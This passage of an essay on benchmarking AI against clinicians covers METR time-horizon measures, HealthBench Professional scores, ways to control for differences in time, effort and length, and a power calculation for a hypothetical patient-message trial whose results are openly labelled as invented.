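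RE-Bench tested the models available at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization. The point where the AI and human performance curves cross can therefore move or disappear within a couple of years.

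METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an example of the horizontal distance. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster, with help from one of two AI models, which METR assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A similar study could measure how many minutes a doctor needs to write a reply as good as a model's.

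METR's better-known "time horizon" also involves human time but isn't a time-budget curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes estimating how long each task takes a human expert and then fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form,

P(model succeeds) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time an expert needs, b is how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That number describes how hard a task the model can complete. It doesn't show how much worse an expert would do with half the time, which is what a comparison with busy doctors needs.

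Both measures depend on people who use their time well. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* mentions that METR gives little weight to its figures on how reliably people succeed, because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If people give up early, their curve flattens and they seem to have reached the limit of their ability.

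Curves from programming may also be a poor guide to medicine. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where success is hard to check. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Replying to a worried patient requires both checkable facts and judgement, so researchers would have to measure its curve separately.

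In medicine, the study by van der Vegt and colleagues comes closest to providing such a curve, but its most striking results compare people by how rushed they felt rather than by their assigned time limits.

### Physicians with unlimited time and web access

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (2026) gave its human participants some of the best conditions in any published comparison. The test consists of 525 conversations between a clinician and a model, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), which also uses it. Whoever takes the test writes the next reply in each conversation, and physicians wrote a separate scoring guide for each case. The score is adjusted for length.

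According to the benchmark's abstract, reprinted by Wizwand, OpenAI also collected replies for every task from physicians in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and web access but no AI help. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the results.

| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
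| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI's product for clinicians led the physicians by 15.3 points, so AI can still have an advantage when doctors have ample time and references. But GPT-5.4 alone led by only 4.4 points, so the other 10.9, about 70% of the lead, came from whatever the product adds to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the physicians, and Grok 4.2 was behind them. In this test, the gap under equal conditions depended on which AI system was tested, and newer models have come out since.

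The choice of cases probably worked against OpenAI's models. Cases that its recent models found difficult were about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool of candidate cases, and about a third came from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. A random sample of clinicians' questions might have produced a larger lead.

Other features may have favored the models. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The conversations took place in ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the physicians had to write the chatbot's next reply. This resembles advising a colleague by message, but few doctors do it often. If the physicians who wrote the scoring guides had seen a model's reply, they may have given credit for points they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

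Professionals with unlimited time may not use much of it. Microsoft's doctors had no time limit either, and they spent under 12 minutes on some of the hardest cases in medicine. HealthBench Professional had no comparison group of physicians working under time pressure, so it measures the gap under good conditions but not how much those conditions helped.

### A control for each difference

Researchers can control most of the differences described so far, but every control costs something and leaves something out.

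| Difference | Control | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Assign clinicians at random to different time limits | More clinicians and longer sessions | The model still works faster |
| Effort | Pay by the hour, with a bonus for quality | Higher fees | Participants know they are in a study |
| Answer length | Set the same word cap for both sides, and keep an uncapped group | More answers to judge | Style may still reveal the author |
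| References | Let both sides search and read the patient's file | Someone may find a published answer | The model has absorbed more text in training |
| Medium | Let each side use the medium it knows | Judges can easily tell the sides apart | Voice and text affect patients differently |
| Dose | Offer both treatments for the same minutes each week | The chatbot loses its constant availability | The same minutes may not help equally |
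| Difficult cases | Give both sides an equal right to decline | Someone else must handle the declined cases | Each side may decline different cases |
| Comparator | Include several, from no help to a specialist team | Specialists are expensive, and some patients go without help | Individuals and teams vary |

An equal right to decline needs a rule, because a cautious doctor might pass on half the cases and a confident model on none. One option is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p then expects

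p − c(1 − p)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer costs 2 points, it pays to answer only when one is more than 67% sure. If it costs 4, the threshold is 80%. Both sides face the same choice, and good judgement about one's own uncertainty earns points. A high penalty suits decisions where a mistake could kill someone, and a low one suits routine questions.

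Some controls conflict. If doctors speak and a model types, judges will know which is which. Researchers can give the judges transcripts instead, but then the judges can't assess tone of voice, as in the AMIE pilot. A study could have judges assess the diagnosis from transcripts and ask the patients about the doctor's or model's manner.

A study of replies to patients' messages could compare the model with no reply, a nurse, a general doctor, a specialist with an hour to spare, and a team whose members confer. No reply is a low standard, like the waiting lists in the therapy trials, and the team is a very high one. Few studies could include all five, but adding one at each end would show where the model falls between them.

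### A trial with patient messages

Suppose a health system finds that a model's replies to patients score higher than its doctors' replies, and wants to know why. It could take a random sample of messages, including those with photographs, and get five replies to each, three from clinicians (with 2 minutes, 10 minutes and no time limit) and two from a model (with and without a length cap). Two minutes is close to the 2.3-minute average that Kummervold and Johnsen measured.

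The researchers would randomly assign each clinician to one time limit, so that nobody carries habits from long replies into short ones. The clinicians and the model could all open the patient's record and search the usual references, and the clinicians could also use anything else except AI. Clinicians in every group would earn the same hourly rate and work in short sessions, and software would record how long they spent. To set the length cap, the researchers could run a pilot with no time limit and choose a length that nine out of ten replies stay under.

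Before any replies are written, other clinicians would list what each patient needs to know. Judges who don't know who wrote each reply would then decide whether it is good enough to send. A reply would fail if it omitted something essential, contained a harmful error or buried the advice in unnecessary text.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Uncapped model and 2-minute clinicians | Roughly the as-deployed gap in a busy clinic |
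| 10-minute and 2-minute clinicians | What eight more minutes are worth |
| Unlimited and 10-minute clinicians | Whether time still helps after ten minutes |
| Uncapped model and unlimited clinicians | The equal-conditions gap when both have ample time |
| Uncapped and capped model | What the model's extra length is worth |
| Capped model and unlimited clinicians | The gap when both write at a similar length |

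The invented results below show why the extra groups matter. The figures are the percentage of replies good enough to send.

| Group | If time explains the lead | If the lead survives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 2 minutes | 45% | 45% |
| Clinicians, 10 minutes | 58% | 48% |
| Clinicians, no limit | 62% | 50% |
| Model, capped | 57% | 57% |
| Model, uncapped | 60% | 60% |

In both cases, a study that compared only the hurried clinicians with the uncapped model would report a 15-point lead for the model. With unlimited time, the clinicians lead by 2 points in one case and trail by 10 in the other. The model's lead shrinks by exactly what the clinicians gain from better conditions, as in the split of the gap described at the start, but here random assignment lets the researchers attribute that gain to time.

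The cap lowers the model's score by 3 points in both columns, so length explains little of its lead. A drop of 15 points would have meant the model depended on long replies, though some of the lost text might have been useful. Random assignment is also better than adjusting for length by regression, because the researchers score actual short replies instead of estimating how they would score.

The strict 2-minute limit is in one way harsher than a real clinic, where a doctor with 20 messages and 40 minutes can spend 30 seconds on a refill request and 6 minutes on chest pain. Giving clinicians 40 minutes for all 20 messages would be more realistic, but the comparison would no longer show what they can do with a difficult message in 2 minutes.

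In other ways the test conditions are too easy, since nobody interrupts the participants and they haven't already worked nine hours. The health system could cheaply measure the effect of the remaining differences by having the judges score the replies its doctors originally sent. If those score lower than the 2-minute replies, fatigue, interruptions or lower effort probably contributed. If they score higher, knowing the patient may have helped.

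### How many replies the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 60% and 50%, as in the second column of the invented results. They want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. The number of replies per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

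The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This formula assumes that every reply is independent, but a careful clinician will tend to write 20 good replies and a careless one 20 poor ones. If each clinician writes m replies and the correlation between replies by the same clinician is ρ, the researchers must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 replies per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 750 replies, or 38 clinicians. If the correlation is 0.10, each group needs about 1,120 replies. With 10 replies per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, each group needs only about 560 replies but 56 clinicians. Whether that saves money depends on whether recruiting clinicians or paying for their time costs more.

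Unlike the clinicians' replies, the AI replies all come from a single model, so collecting more of them won't show how other models would do. The result applies only to one version of that model with one set of instructions. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about AI in general have to test several models, and HealthBench Professional shows how much their results can differ.

With 38 clinicians in each group and 20 messages each, the trial would need 760 messages. The 2-minute group would work for about 25 hours and the 10-minute group for up to 127. If the unlimited group averaged 15 minutes per message, it would need 190 hours. Five replies to each message make 3,800 replies, and two judges spending three minutes on each would need 380 hours. Researchers understandably prefer to reuse old scores or let a language model do the judging, but the whole trial would take about 720 hours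 of clinicians' time, which is modest compared with the time needed to reorganize a health system.

Showing that an advantage has disappeared takes a much larger study than detecting a 10-point lead. If the clinicians with unlimited time scored 62% and the model 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from the model being about 8 points behind to 4 points ahead. The health system could conclude that the model no longer had a 15-point lead, but not that the two were equally good. To show that they differ by less than 5 points, with 80% power and true scores near 50%, each group would need about 1,700 independent replies, or 3,340 with 20 per clinician. Studies that find "no significant difference" in a few dozen replies are far too small to show this.

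### The objection that equal conditions are artificial

The equal-conditions gap is the wrong measure for some decisions, such as a clinic manager's choice of who or what should answer messages this month, because no clinic will give its doctors unlimited time for every message. Firestone accepts that equating conditions is sometimes impossible or undesirable, and that a single test needn't apply all three of his guidelines.

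But artificial conditions are often the only way to find a cause. A puppet show with toys floating in mid-air revealed what babies knew about gravity because babies don't see that at home. If every doctor in a clinic is always busy, the clinic's records can't show what those doctors would do with more time.

Equal conditions can also be unfair to the model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A specialist with an afternoon to write a reply is a useful standard for judgement, but most patients will never get a reply from one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models, which can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to their competence. A tight word limit might be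 one such reason. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, similarly found that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret a machine's results.

The equal-conditions gap is also useful in practice because working conditions can change. The as-deployed gap applies only to clinics about as busy as the one in the study, while results at several time limits help predict what would happen in a quieter or busier clinic. In the invented trial, giving doctors eight more minutes per message raises their share of good replies by 13 points if time explains the model's lead, and by 3 points if it doesn't. At 40 messages a day, those extra minutes add up to more than five hours of doctors' time. A clinic might reasonably pay for a gain of 13 points but probably not for 3, and in either case it might decide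 that the model is cheaper.
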